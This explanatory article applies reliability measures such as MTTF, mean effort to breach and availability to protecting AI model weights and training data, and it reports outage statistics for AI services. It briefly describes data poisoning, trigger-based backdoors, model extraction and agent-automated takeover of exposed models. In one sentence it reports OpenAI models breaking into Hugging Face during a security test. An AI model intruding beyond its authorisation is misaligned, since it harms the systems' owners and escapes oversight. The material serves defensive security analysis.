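# Using dependability metrics to measure the security of AI model weights and training data

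## Model weights, training data and the vocabulary of dependability

Dependability engineering studies how computer systems fail, how often they fail and how quickly they return to service. Telephone companies, disk manufacturers and website operators use its measures, such as the "99.9% availability" promised in some contracts. AI security is a newer field, and part of it concerns protecting an AI developer's model weights and training data, together called the *model assets*. If a developer could quote a mean time between thefts, as disk manufacturers quote a mean time between failures, customers and regulators would have a number to compare. Whether that number would be meaningful depends on what the assets are and how dependability engineering defines its terms.

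### Weights and training data

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model outputs. Training usually starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the model's outputs on the training examples come close to the desired ones. The weights are stored in one or more files. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To answer queries, a server loads the weights into memory and combines them with each query through many multiplications and additions. A copy of the weights works as well as the original, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

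In a 2024 report on the security of AI developers, RAND, the US research organisation, treated model weights as the critical point to protect. Weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief who obtains them can abuse them almost without restraint. In a later report, RAND contrasted weights with the know-how behind them, which sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A developer can keep weights in one place and guard them there, which is harder to do with know-how.

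Training data are the examples from which a model's weights get their values. They can be text, images or sensor readings, with labels that give the right answer where the task needs them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) that the examples and their labels determine the model's behaviour, so whoever creates and labels the data directly influences it. Collecting, cleaning and labelling a large dataset is expensive, and many developers take datasets from outside. Many also start with someone else's finished model and train it further on their own data, and the new model can inherit the original's weaknesses. The NCSC identified the training stage as a high-value target because it brings the valuable assets together with software, data and models from elsewhere.

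Model weights and training data can also change or pass to new owners. Some systems keep learning after release, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* noted that such a system may produce a new version several times a day, each of which needs a new security assessment. The UK government also added a principle to its AI security code on transferring ownership of a model or its training data and on taking a model out of use.

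### Theft, alteration and counterfeiting

A thief with access to the developer's servers can copy the weights. SecurityWeek gave the example of a model that detects financial fraud. A criminal who holds its weights can study how it recognises fraud and work out how to evade it. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* described attacks that need only the ability to send a model queries. *Model extraction* means building a copy of a model, or recovering some of its weights, from its answers. *Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. Some attackers also extract samples of the training data from the deployed model.

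Many attackers want to run a model at someone else's expense, not steal the file. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Google's threat intelligence group found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some of these sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. Criminals and state-linked groups also break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reported on attackers who used an AI agent to automate the takeover of exposed models. AI systems can also break in without being sent by a criminal. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during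 a security test in 2026.

*Poisoning* means altering training data before a model is trained so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small mark in an image. The attacker may be a data supplier, an outsider who can edit a public source, or a paid labeller. NCSC recommended vetting labellers or at least ensuring that no single labeller handles a large part of the dataset. An attacker can also change the finished weights directly. SecurityWeek mentioned that altered weights could disrupt production in manufacturing.

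Counterfeiting works because a buyer cannot tell by looking at a file of numbers who produced it or what it was made from. An attacker can publish a model with a backdoor for others to download and build on. The NCSC warned that the risk of contamination rises when developers use models whose makers do not disclose how they made them.

### Faults, errors and failures

Computer scientists began work on a common vocabulary for failures in 1980, and a 1992 book covered attacks as well as accidents. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues expanded and refined that vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). In their terms, a system's *service* is its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the system's intended function. A *failure* is an event in which delivered service departs from correct service, and the *outage* that follows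 lasts until correct service resumes. An *error* is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause, real or supposed, of an error.

A fault can lead to an error, and an error to a failure, sometimes long afterwards. Suppose an attacker inserts altered records into a training set and the resulting model has a backdoor. The backdoor is a fault, and it stays dormant until an input contains the trigger. The fault then becomes active and makes the intermediate values inside the model incorrect, which is the error. Many errors never reach the output, but if this one does, users get a wrong answer and the service has failed.

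Whether a problem is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. David Patterson illustrated this with disks in *An Introduction to Dependability* (2002). A disk that cannot read a sector has failed, but for the array containing that disk, the unreadable sector is only a fault, which the array may correct. The same applies to model assets. A data supplier who delivers mislabelled images has failed, but for the developer who trains on them, the wrong labels are a fault whose effects may show up much later or never.

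Avižienis and colleagues made malicious faults a separate class in this scheme and listed three goals behind them: to disrupt service, to access confidential information, or to modify the system improperly. Some malicious faults are logic planted in the system, such as a Trojan horse or a trapdoor, and a backdoor in a model fits that description well. Others are intrusion attempts from outside. An intrusion normally succeeds only if the system already has a *vulnerability*, which they define as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm.

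### The attributes

The 2004 taxonomy defines dependability in two ways. The older definition is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The other is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which has the advantage of allowing for a system that sometimes fails. Four of the attributes of dependability matter most for model assets, along with authenticity, which is a secondary attribute in the taxonomy.

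| Attribute | Definition | An example of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | A server cannot load the weights, and customers get no answers |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The service drops out many times a day, if only for seconds |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alteration | An intruder edits the weight file, or a labeller enters false labels |
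| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | An intruder copies the weights |
| Authenticity | Integrity of both content and stated origin | A file bears one developer's name, but another made it |

The last two attributes on the list are *safety*, the absence of catastrophic consequences, and *maintainability*, the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. Security is not listed separately because Avižienis and colleagues regarded it as a combination of confidentiality, availability for authorised actions only, and integrity, with "improper" in the definition of integrity taken to mean "unauthorised".

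They called authenticity a secondary attribute, meaning one that refines a primary attribute for a particular kind of information. They defined it for messages as the integrity of a message's content and origin, and possibly of other details such as the time of sending. Under this definition, a file with unaltered contents is still not authentic if its stated origin is false.

They also suggested how to grade the severity of a failure for each attribute. For availability, the criterion is how long the outage lasts. For integrity, it is how far the corruption extends and whether the data can be recovered. For confidentiality, it is the type of information disclosed. Only the availability criterion is a length of time, which is easy to measure.

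Avižienis, Laprie and Randell observed in an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, that availability, reliability and safety all presuppose integrity, while confidentiality may not, because an eavesdropper can learn secrets without altering anything. Weights can be stolen in the same way while the service keeps answering queries correctly. SecurityWeek pointed out that a skilled intruder can copy the file and leave without changing it, and the owner may never find out.

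### Mean times and availability

Availability and reliability have well-established measures, which treat a system as something that alternates between correct service and outage. The *mean time to failure* (MTTF) is the average length of a period of correct service. The *mean time to repair* (MTTR) is the average length of an outage. Patterson used the first as a measure of reliability, with its reciprocal, 1/MTTF, as the failure rate, and combined the two into availability:

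$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

Steady-state availability is the long-run share of time in which a system delivers correct service. In an invented example, a server that uses a model to answer queries runs for an average of 720 hours (30 days) before it fails, and a repair takes 2 hours. Its availability is 720/722, or 99.72%. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that comes to about 12 failures and 24 hours of outage.

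The formula depends only on the ratio of the two times. A server that fails every 36 hours and recovers in 6 minutes also has an availability of 99.72%, but it fails about 243 times a year. The second server may well be better for someone reading a web page, but it is much worse for someone running a computation that must restart after each interruption, so reliability needs its own measure.

MTTF is also easy to misread. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that a system runs for a time *t* without failing is e^(−*t*/MTTF), so the server in the first example has only a 37% chance of reaching its MTTF of 720 hours without a failure. Patterson made a similar point about disks with a rated MTTF of a million hours, more than a century, although their manufacturers expect them to last five years. MTTF describes the failure rate of a large population of disks during their working lives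 and does not predict how long one disk will run.

Engineers can add the failure rates of a system's parts to get the failure rate of the whole. Patterson worked through a storage system with a controller, a power supply, a fan, a cable and five disks. Their rates sum to 18 failures per million hours, which gives the system an MTTF of 55,555 hours and, if each repair takes a day, an availability of about 99.96%. The sum is valid only if the parts fail independently and their age doesn't affect their chance of failing. Patterson warned that failures are often not independent in practice, since a failed fan can overheat everything near it. He recommended the calculation for comparing designs, not for predicting what an operator will see.

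The same article classes break-ins with operators' mistakes. An operator's mistakes may be roughly independent of one another, but break-ins are less likely to be, because an intruder who has found one weakness looks for others.

### What the taxonomy left open

Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus yet on how to measure dependability and security, so they left measures out of the common ground they were trying to document. Later in the paper they gave a deeper reason, which was that specialists at the time considered it unfeasible, or not meaningful, to evaluate security against intentional faults because there was no widely accepted basis in probability theory for doing so. They also admitted that, for lack of space, they had not given confidentiality the attention it deserves. Their list of future work included techniques for protecting confidentiality and establishing authenticity,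 and a search for unified measures of dependability and security.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explained why an adversary makes such a basis hard to find. With enough data, one can estimate accident rates fairly well because the causes change little over time. Attackers, however, change their methods and choose where to strike. A failure that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that cause it. Security specialists therefore tend to ask about the worst case, while reliability engineers would ask about the average.

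Every measure above requires somebody to decide whether the service is correct, which is harder when a model has learned its behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged that failures can be disputable even in ordinary systems. Developers may not fully understand how a learned model reaches its outputs, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that checking its behaviour over the billions of inputs it might receive can be almost impossible. An engineer can time a server outage, but it is much less clear when a poisoned model stopped giving correct service, or what would count as repairing a disclosure.

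Some of these measures may therefore not be meaningful when the asset is learned and an adversary causes the failure. Researchers have proposed substitutes where time seems to be the wrong unit, such as *attacker effort* (the time, skill and money an attacker spends before a breach) and *leakage* (how much an observation improves an adversary's ability to guess a secret).

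## Treating a security breach as a system failure

In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, the reliability researchers Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) made an early and detailed proposal for using attacker effort to measure security. They wanted to measure a computer system's security as engineers measure its reliability, by how it behaves in use. They complained that existing ratings, such as the US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria (the Orange Book), instead graded systems by the safeguards in their design and development. Such safeguards may well help, but nobody can work out from a system's level how often attackers will get in, or even be sure that the higher-rated of two systems is more secure in use. The same complaint applies to later schemes that grade the protection of model weights by level.

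### Breach for failure, effort for time

Littlewood and colleagues defined a *breach* as an event in which the system's behaviour deviates from its security requirements. They avoided the word "policy" because a written policy can be wrong, and they let an owner classify an event as a breach afterwards even if nobody had foreseen it. Their idea of an attack was equally broad and included listening to network traffic, bribing or blackmailing staff, and planting a Trojan horse before the system goes into service.

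| Reliability | Security | Example for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Breach | An intruder copies the weight file |
| Fault | Vulnerability | A storage server accepts an easily guessed password |
| Operating environment | Attackers' behaviour, together with ordinary use | Criminals, rivals and staff with access |
| Operating time | Attacker effort | Hours of skilled work, or money for a bribe |
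| Failure rate | Breaches per unit of effort | One theft per 1,000 hours of attack |
| Mean time to failure | Mean effort to the next breach | 1,000 hours of attack |
| Chance of running for a given time without failure | Chance of withstanding a given effort | 90% for a 100-hour attack |

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security against attacker effort instead of time. This effort includes work that the attacker does elsewhere, such as practising on another system. A server that nobody attacks can run for years without an intentional breach, but those years are no evidence that it would withstand an attack. Reliability engineers sometimes face a milder version of this problem. A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so it makes more sense to count its failures per demand than per hour. Effort also suits attacks in which time hardly matters.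 The chance that a bribe succeeds depends on its size, and someone who plants a Trojan horse does nearly all the work before the system is running.

An owner usually still wants to know how many months or years to expect between breaches. That requires knowing both how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers spend over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaching a server takes 1,000 hours of effort on average and that attackers together spend 50 hours a month on it. They will succeed about once every 20 months. If the developer then puts a much more valuable model on the server and attackers raise their effort to 500 hours a month, they will succeed about once every two months, although the defences are the same. Littlewood and colleagues preferred to study only how breaches depend on effort, because that relationship is much more a property of the system than the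 amount of effort attackers spend.

Researchers disagree on whether a breach is itself a failure. *Security in a Dependability Perspective*, by Jonsson and Olovsson of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, defines a breach as an event that creates an error or a vulnerability in the system, which may or may not lead to a failure later. Under this definition, an intruder who takes control of the server holding the weights has committed a breach, even if the intruder leaves without the file. A developer who counts only thefts will report a larger mean effort to breach for the same server, so any published figure would need to include the definition used.

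### Ten campaigns and one flaw

Let *E* be the effort that attackers must spend before the next breach. In the simplest case, each further hour of attack has the same small chance of success whatever has happened before. *E* then has an exponential distribution, and the formula for a machine with a constant failure rate carries over, with effort *x* in place of time:

$$R(x) = P(E > x) = e^{-\lambda x}$$

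Here λ is the number of breaches per unit of effort, and the mean effort to breach is 1/λ. If the mean were a hypothetical 1,000 hours, a 100-hour campaign would succeed with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The chance that at least one of ten independent 100-hour campaigns succeeds would be 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, the same as for a single 1,000-hour campaign. Littlewood and colleagues noticed that this makes many small attacks equivalent to a few large ones, and they doubted that equivalence.

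Now suppose that all ten campaigns depend on one flaw. There is a 9.5% chance that the server has the flaw, in which case every attacker finds it within 100 hours. Otherwise, nobody gets in. Each campaign still has a 9.5% chance of success, but the ten succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one breach is 9.5% instead of 63%. The chance of ten breaches is also 9.5%, compared with about 6 in 100 billion for independent campaigns. The average number of breaches is 0.95 in both cases, so an owner who knows only the average cannot distinguish occasional separate thefts from a small risk of ten at once.

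Whether attack campaigns are independent also affects what the owner can conclude from a period without a breach. If ten independent campaigns have failed, the server has withstood 1,000 hours of effort. If all ten depend on the same flaw, the first failure proves that the flaw is absent, and the other nine add no evidence. A developer's report that a hundred testers failed to reach the weights is therefore weak evidence of security unless readers know how much the testers' methods differed.

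Real attackers probably fall between these extremes. Littlewood and colleagues suggested that they might all choose from the same fairly small set of methods, and asked whether cooperating attackers could do better by deliberately choosing different ones. Similarly, if ten developers store their weights with the same software, one flaw in it exposes all ten. Adding up their separate breach rates, as Patterson added up the failure rates of disks and fans, would hide this shared risk.

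### Students against workstations

Littlewood and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether time, skill and money can be combined into a single measure of effort, how the effort needed for a breach is distributed, and how attackers' successes depend on one another. In early 1993, some of them joined researchers at Chalmers to find out whether collecting the data was feasible. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, described what they believed to be the first experiment of its kind.

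The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server, which other people kept using as usual. The organisers recruited final-year engineering students with a strong interest in computers, gave them ordinary user accounts and forbade them to work together. The students had physical access to the workstations but not the file server. They filled in a form before, during and after each attack, and another for each breach, recording the time they had spent and the reward they felt they had gained. They were to receive a fixed fee, and the organisers told them that a points scheme would decide the prizes, although no such scheme existed at the start.

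Thirteen of the 22 people who attended the briefing sent in at least one report. Over seven weeks they submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students already knew or could carry out with existing software. Nine students tried restarting a workstation in a mode that gives whoever is at the keyboard full control of it. All nine succeeded, and seven went on to take over the whole system. Six students ran password-guessing programs, and four reported success. Another student used a program that recorded other people's keystrokes and collected 28 passwords, including the system administrator's.

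Nine successes out of nine with the same trick look much more like the shared flaw than like independent campaigns. The students were not supposed to be in contact with one another, but they had learned the same well-known methods.

The experiment was less successful at measuring effort. Some students reported the restart and the takeover that followed as one breach and others as two, and some put several unrelated attacks on one form. Olovsson and colleagues therefore warned that the breach totals meant little. Their automatic log recorded more than 73,000 commands but did not cover the work students did on other computers. The researchers had chosen attackers of similar skill to avoid having to quantify expertise, a problem that remained unsolved.

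*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed, and a companion article by the same pair, *Security intrusion process* (1997), adds that their few successes are mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, they work through known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have to invent new methods, and their success rate falls again. The times between breaches in the standard phase seemed to follow an exponential distribution, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that traditional reliability methods might apply.

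This is the best experimental support for the analogy, but it covers only the middle phase. It describes students trying known attacks on an ordinary network. A developer who has already blocked the known attacks would care most about the innovative phase, where successes are rare and so there is little data.

### Mean effort on a privilege graph

In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche of LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, calculated effort from a system's configuration instead of observing attackers. They drew the system as a *privilege graph*, in which each node is a set of privileges, such as those of one user. An arrow from one node to another means that someone with the first set of privileges can obtain the second, for example, by guessing a password or altering a program that another user will run. Every arrow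 has a success rate λ, and the effort needed to follow it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ.

The *mean effort to security failure* (METF) is the average effort an attacker needs to get from a given starting node to a target, such as the administrator's account. If there is only one route, the METF is the sum of the mean efforts of its steps. If there are several, it depends on how the attacker chooses among them. Ortalo and colleagues rejected the idea that attackers take the shortest route, because finding it requires knowing the whole graph in advance, and mapping the graph requires privileges the attacker lacks. They compared two other assumptions. An attacker with *total memory* can return at any time to an option passed over earlier. A *memoryless* attacker considers only the arrows that leave the latest node.

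The choice of attacker model matters a good deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a contractor can reach a developer's weights in two steps, with mean efforts of 10 and 100 units. The METF is 110. An administrator then opens a second route, with steps of 10 and 1,000. For an attacker with total memory, the METF falls to about 101, as expected when an attacker gains an option. For a memoryless attacker, it rises to 555, because half of such attackers start on the long route and stay on it, so by this measure the new vulnerability makes the weights five times as hard to steal.

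Ortalo and colleagues tried both versions on a real network with about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations. Their software checked for 13 common types of vulnerability every day from June 1995 to July 1996 and built 385 graphs. The attacker was any registered user, and the targets were full control of the system and the privileges of the administrators' group. They didn't ask anyone to fix the vulnerabilities, because they wanted to see how the measures responded to ordinary changes. For example, one user let everyone edit a file that ran whenever he logged in, so an attacker could have planted a Trojan horse in it.

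The total-memory METF fell whenever a single new vulnerability appeared, though sometimes by very little. However, its computing time grew so quickly with the number of routes that the program often could not finish. The memoryless METF could always be computed but sometimes rose when security had worsened. When a wrong permission on an important file opened a route to the target from nearly every user's account, the program could not compute the total-memory METF, and the memoryless METF rose. Simpler measures did no better. The number of routes changed so often that it would have set off many needless alarms, while the length of the shortest route changed only three times in the whole period for both targets combined.

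The success rates were also guesses. Ortalo and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities into four levels of difficulty, each ten times harder than the last, and admitted that the assignments were rather arbitrary. They argued that this mattered little for tracking whether one system was getting better or worse. A METF of 300 on this scale does not mean 300 hours, and it is not comparable with another organisation's figure.

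### Secrecy as a share of time

A third group, Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues (2004), borrowed the availability formula in *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes of intrusion tolerant systems*. They wanted to treat security as a quality of service alongside availability. They studied *intrusion-tolerant systems*, which keep working when an attack partly succeeds. Such a system moves between states, including being in good order, vulnerable and under attack. After an attack, it may recover, run at reduced capacity, fail, or carry on compromised but undetected.

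In a *semi-Markov model*, the next state depends only on the present one, but the time that the system spends in a state can follow any distribution, so the model does not need the exponential assumption. If ν is the share of all moves that lead into a state and *h* is the average length of a stay there, the long-run share of time in state *i* is:

$$\pi_i = \frac{\nu_i h_i}{\sum_j \nu_j h_j}$$

Trivedi, Kim and colleagues, in *Dependability and Security Models*, applied this approach to SITAR, an intrusion-tolerant server design. They considered a web-server flaw that lets an attacker read all the server's files. Confidentiality is lost when the server is in the failed state or the undetected compromised state, so they measured it as 1 minus the share of time spent in those two states. They also described a database model in which an item's integrity is the share of time the item is clean.

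A hypothetical server that holds a model's weights spends 980 hours of an average cycle in states in which the weights are safe. In half of the cycles, an intruder also has undetected access for 40 hours, which adds 20 hours to the average cycle. The server's confidentiality is therefore 980/1,000, or 98%. That would be respectable for availability, but 40 hours is ample time to copy the weights, and the intruder still has the copy after the server is restored. The measure makes more sense for a database, where a repair can restore an altered item.

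The models also need numbers for every transition between states and for how long the system stays in each state. Carnì, Cerra and Grimaldi (2010), in *An Approach to Measure the Operational Security of Intrusion Tolerant Systems*, worked through three imaginary systems with high, medium and low protection. They obtained availabilities of 98%, 89% and 78%, integrities of 94%, 83% and 74%, and mean times to security failure of 941, 335 and 253 in relative units. They chose the inputs for each level themselves, so the results confirm that the calculation puts the levels in the expected order but don't show how long a real server would last. Without details about the system, they also set confidentiality equal to integrity. That would be wrong for model weights, because theft breaches confidentiality but leaves the file intact.

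### Attackers who choose, learn and stop

All three approaches need a success rate that stays constant long enough to estimate, and attackers' behavior may change it. Attackers try what looks most promising first, so Littlewood and colleagues expected the chance of success per hour to fall during a campaign. Attackers also learn from their failures and from each other, which should raise the chance. Littlewood and colleagues raised the possibility that these two tendencies cancel out, leaving something close to an exponential distribution. An owner who faces many short attacks in succession has a better case for assuming a constant rate than one who faces a single patient attacker. Littlewood and colleagues also allowed that some systems might never be breached, however much effort an attacker makes. The mean effort to breach would then be infinite, even if most attackers got in quickly.

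Data from real intrusions are evidence against a constant rate. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) covered more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The log-normal distribution fitted the times between detected intrusions significantly better than the exponential, and the Pareto distribution was a better fit for the time to the first intrusion. Both allow for many short waits and a few very long ones, so the mean is a poor guide to what a typical owner will experience. The time to compromise also tended to shorten with each successive intrusion. Littlewood and colleagues had predicted something similar, because an attacker can easily reuse a vulnerability that the owner has not repaired. The study's figures include only detected intrusions, although undetected ones matter most when a file is stolen.

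How much effort attackers will make depends on the reward. At Chalmers, activity had fallen so low after five weeks that the organisers announced a closing date to revive it. Students working for a modest fee and the chance of a prize will give up long before a criminal group or an intelligence service that wants a valuable model. The results therefore cover small efforts, while a developer of such a model worries more about large ones.

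Some attackers also profit before any breach occurs. Littlewood and colleagues gave the example of an attacker who works through a finite list of possible passwords. Each wrong guess shortens the list, and the attacker can sell the shortened list. They concluded that a full model would have to track how reward accumulates with effort, as well as count breaches. Model extraction works much like this, because each answer to a query can bring the attacker a little closer to a usable copy, though no single answer is the breach.

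The system and the attackers' tools also change. In the LAAS records, one user's mistake with one file could change the METF overnight. An estimate in hours of human work also becomes out of date once attackers automate that work, as they did with the AI agent in Markovic's report that took over exposed models. Copies of one agent would probably try similar methods in a similar order, so the independence assumption would be even less plausible for them than it was for the students.

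For the same reasons, a measurement from one system may not hold for another. Littlewood and colleagues insisted that a mean effort to breach always applies to a system in a particular threatening environment. The most popular attack at Chalmers needed physical access to a workstation, which a cloud provider's customers do not have. Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, hoped to learn more about real attackers from *honeypots*, decoy computers set up to attract them. They cited a honeypot project in which a standard Linux installation lasted 72 hours before someone broke in, while the fastest manual break-in took 15 minutes. Such records can show attackers' methods and how attacks are related, but Deswarte and Kaâniche did not expect them to yield the plausible attack rates or effort distributions that a reliability calculation needs.

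### Comparing designs

Sixteen years after Littlewood and colleagues' proposal, Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed 90 papers published between 1981 and 2008 and found that the validity of most of the methods was still unclear. Few researchers had tested their methods against data from systems in operation, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields, including reliability, without much evidence that they held for security. This criticism applies only partly to the work at Chalmers and LAAS. Both groups collected data, but neither could check predicted effort against that of real attackers.

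Supporters of modelling had already answered some of this criticism by claiming less for their numbers. Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi, in *Model-Based Evaluation* (2004), conceded that attackers learn and that their successes are correlated in ways that are hard to model. But a designer choosing between systems that do not exist yet has no breach records for them and must assume something about how attackers will behave. A model makes these assumptions explicit, and the designer can vary them to see which ones affect the result. Madan and Trivedi (2004), in *Security modeling and quantification of intrusion tolerant systems using attack-response graph*, added that breach records arrive only after the damage. In *Model-based validation of an intrusion-tolerant information system* (2004), designers used a model's results to guide their design and to decide whether it met a stated requirement for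 surviving attacks.

This defence is reasonable but limited, because a ranking of designs can also be wrong. Suppose a developer is choosing between two ways to store a model's weights. Design A has one strong barrier with a mean effort of 500 hours. Design B has three weaker barriers in sequence, each with a mean effort of 200 hours, for a total of 600. B ranks higher as long as its barriers take more than 167 hours each on average. If the figure for A is sound, the developer may be able to justify "more than 167" even without being able to justify the figure of 200. The calculation also assumes that passing one barrier brings an attacker no closer to passing the next. If the password for the first barrier also opens the other two, the mean effort for B is only 200 hours, and A is the better choice.

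## Availability and file integrity of models and datasets

Engineers who run training clusters and public chatbots have thousands of failures on record, most of them accidental, while researchers who tried to estimate breach rates had few breaches to count. The classical dependability measures work for these engineers much as Patterson described. They are harder to use when a service keeps responding but gives bad answers, and when someone causes the faults on purpose.

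### Interruptions in training

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, for weeks or months. The GPUs work in step, so one faulty chip can halt them all. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, and hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. At that rate, a single GPU would fail about once in five years. The time between failures is short only because many small failure rates add up, as they did for Patterson's disks and fans.

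Engineers measure the availability of a training job by its *effective training time ratio*, the share of elapsed time in which the job makes progress. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached a ratio of up to 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Its fault-handling system, ByteRobust, resolved 175 interruptions in that job, or about one every 12 hours. Engineers caused 20 of them deliberately to change code or data. If the ratio was 97% throughout, the job lost about 65 hours, or 22 minutes per interruption.

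Some of the lost time is spent repeating work. A training job regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and anything else it needs to resume. If it does so every 30 minutes, a failure erases 15 minutes of progress on average. ByteRobust saves a checkpoint at every training step, which slows training by less than 1%, and keeps backups where a single fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the copy. Frequent checkpoints and backups improve availability, but each extra copy of the weights gives attackers another opportunity to steal them.

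The rest of the time is spent noticing the failure, finding the faulty machine and restarting. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Nearly 40,000 were explicit failures, which produce an error message or other clear sign. Engineers typically detected these within about a minute and located the cause in 2 to 15 minutes. About 6,000 were implicit failures, in which a job hangs, slows down or starts producing nonsense without explanation. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang manually. The count also includes about 2,300 incidents in which jobs had trouble with file storage, so it covers access to stored data as well as faulty chips.

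ByteDance keeps four spare machines ready for a job on 1,024, which is enough for 99% of cases. When Wan and colleagues tested this arrangement, they weighted the possible numbers of failed machines by a binomial distribution, which assumes that machines fail independently. A network switch failure violates this assumption because it disables 32 machines at once, so they added that case separately and gave it a probability of 1%.

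The three-month job had 155 unplanned interruptions. If these were independent, chance alone would leave the estimated failure rate uncertain by only about 8%. A developer who has had one theft of weights, or none, cannot estimate a theft rate nearly as precisely.

### Outages of public services

Most people use a model through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' software query the model. Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected the outage and incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024 (*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, 2025). The table gives their results for five of the eight services.

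| Service | Mean time between incidents | Mean time to resolve | Average availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 5.64 days | 2.56 hours | 99.82% |
| ChatGPT | 4.01 days | 3.64 hours | 99.66% |
| Anthropic API | 5.22 days | 2.81 hours | 99.92% |
| Claude | 4.79 days | 3.16 hours | 99.84% |
| Character.AI | 8.74 days | 3.95 hours | 99.59% |

Applying Patterson's formula to the other columns does not give the listed availability. An incident every 4.01 days that takes 3.64 hours to resolve would give ChatGPT an availability of 96.2%, not 99.66%. The figures differ partly because the times cover every reported incident, including minor ones, while availability counts only outages. OpenAI also counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a relatively small fraction of users, as 0.3 minutes. If partial outages counted in full, ChatGPT's availability would be 99.36%. All three percentages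 describe the same service, so a contract that promises "99.5% availability" is incomplete unless it states how downtime is counted.

The recorded length of an outage depends on how its start is defined. On 10 April 2024, ChatGPT users began reporting problems at around 17:30. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56, found the cause at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and declared the incident resolved at 20:56. The official time to resolve was three hours, but some users had problems for nearly three and a half.

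Failures also come in clusters rather than at a constant rate. At a constant rate, the median time between incidents for OpenAI's API would be 3.9 days, or 69% of the mean, but the actual median was 1.99 days. Chu and colleagues also found that incidents peak between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have more of them on weekdays. Availability as a share of time is still valid, because it does not depend on a constant rate. But if outages fall in busy hours, the share of requests that fail is larger than the share of minutes lost.

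More recent figures are in the same range. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai over the 90 days to 4 September 2026, or roughly 8 and 13 hours without service. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) had reported 98.82% for claude.ai, or about 25 hours. According to OpenAI's *System status*, the company's percentages combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a customer who relies on one model may have had more or less downtime than the average.

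Measuring availability also requires choosing what counts as part of the service, as with Patterson's disk and array. Anthropic logged a fault of about 24 hours in the tools that let Claude read Microsoft 365 mail and calendars, and traced it to Microsoft. Customers who used Claude to manage appointments lost the service they were paying for, but those who used it to write code were unaffected.

Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different providers and suggested that users could keep one service as a backup for another. If ChatGPT and claude.ai failed independently at their summer 2026 rates, both would be down together for about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September 2026, incidents at the two companies overlapped for 78 minutes. The comparison is rough because these were periods of increased errors, not complete outages. Notebookcheck found that neither company had named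 a cause, and the overlap may have been a coincidence. But customers usually can't tell which cloud infrastructure two providers share, and without knowing that, they can't rely on the 11-minute estimate.

Providers publish their own availability figures, so an outside check is useful. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted the days on which user complaints exceeded ten times a service's median. Four major AI apps had a total of 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the rise may reflect user growth, because an app that is gaining users quickly will more easily pass a threshold based on an earlier median.

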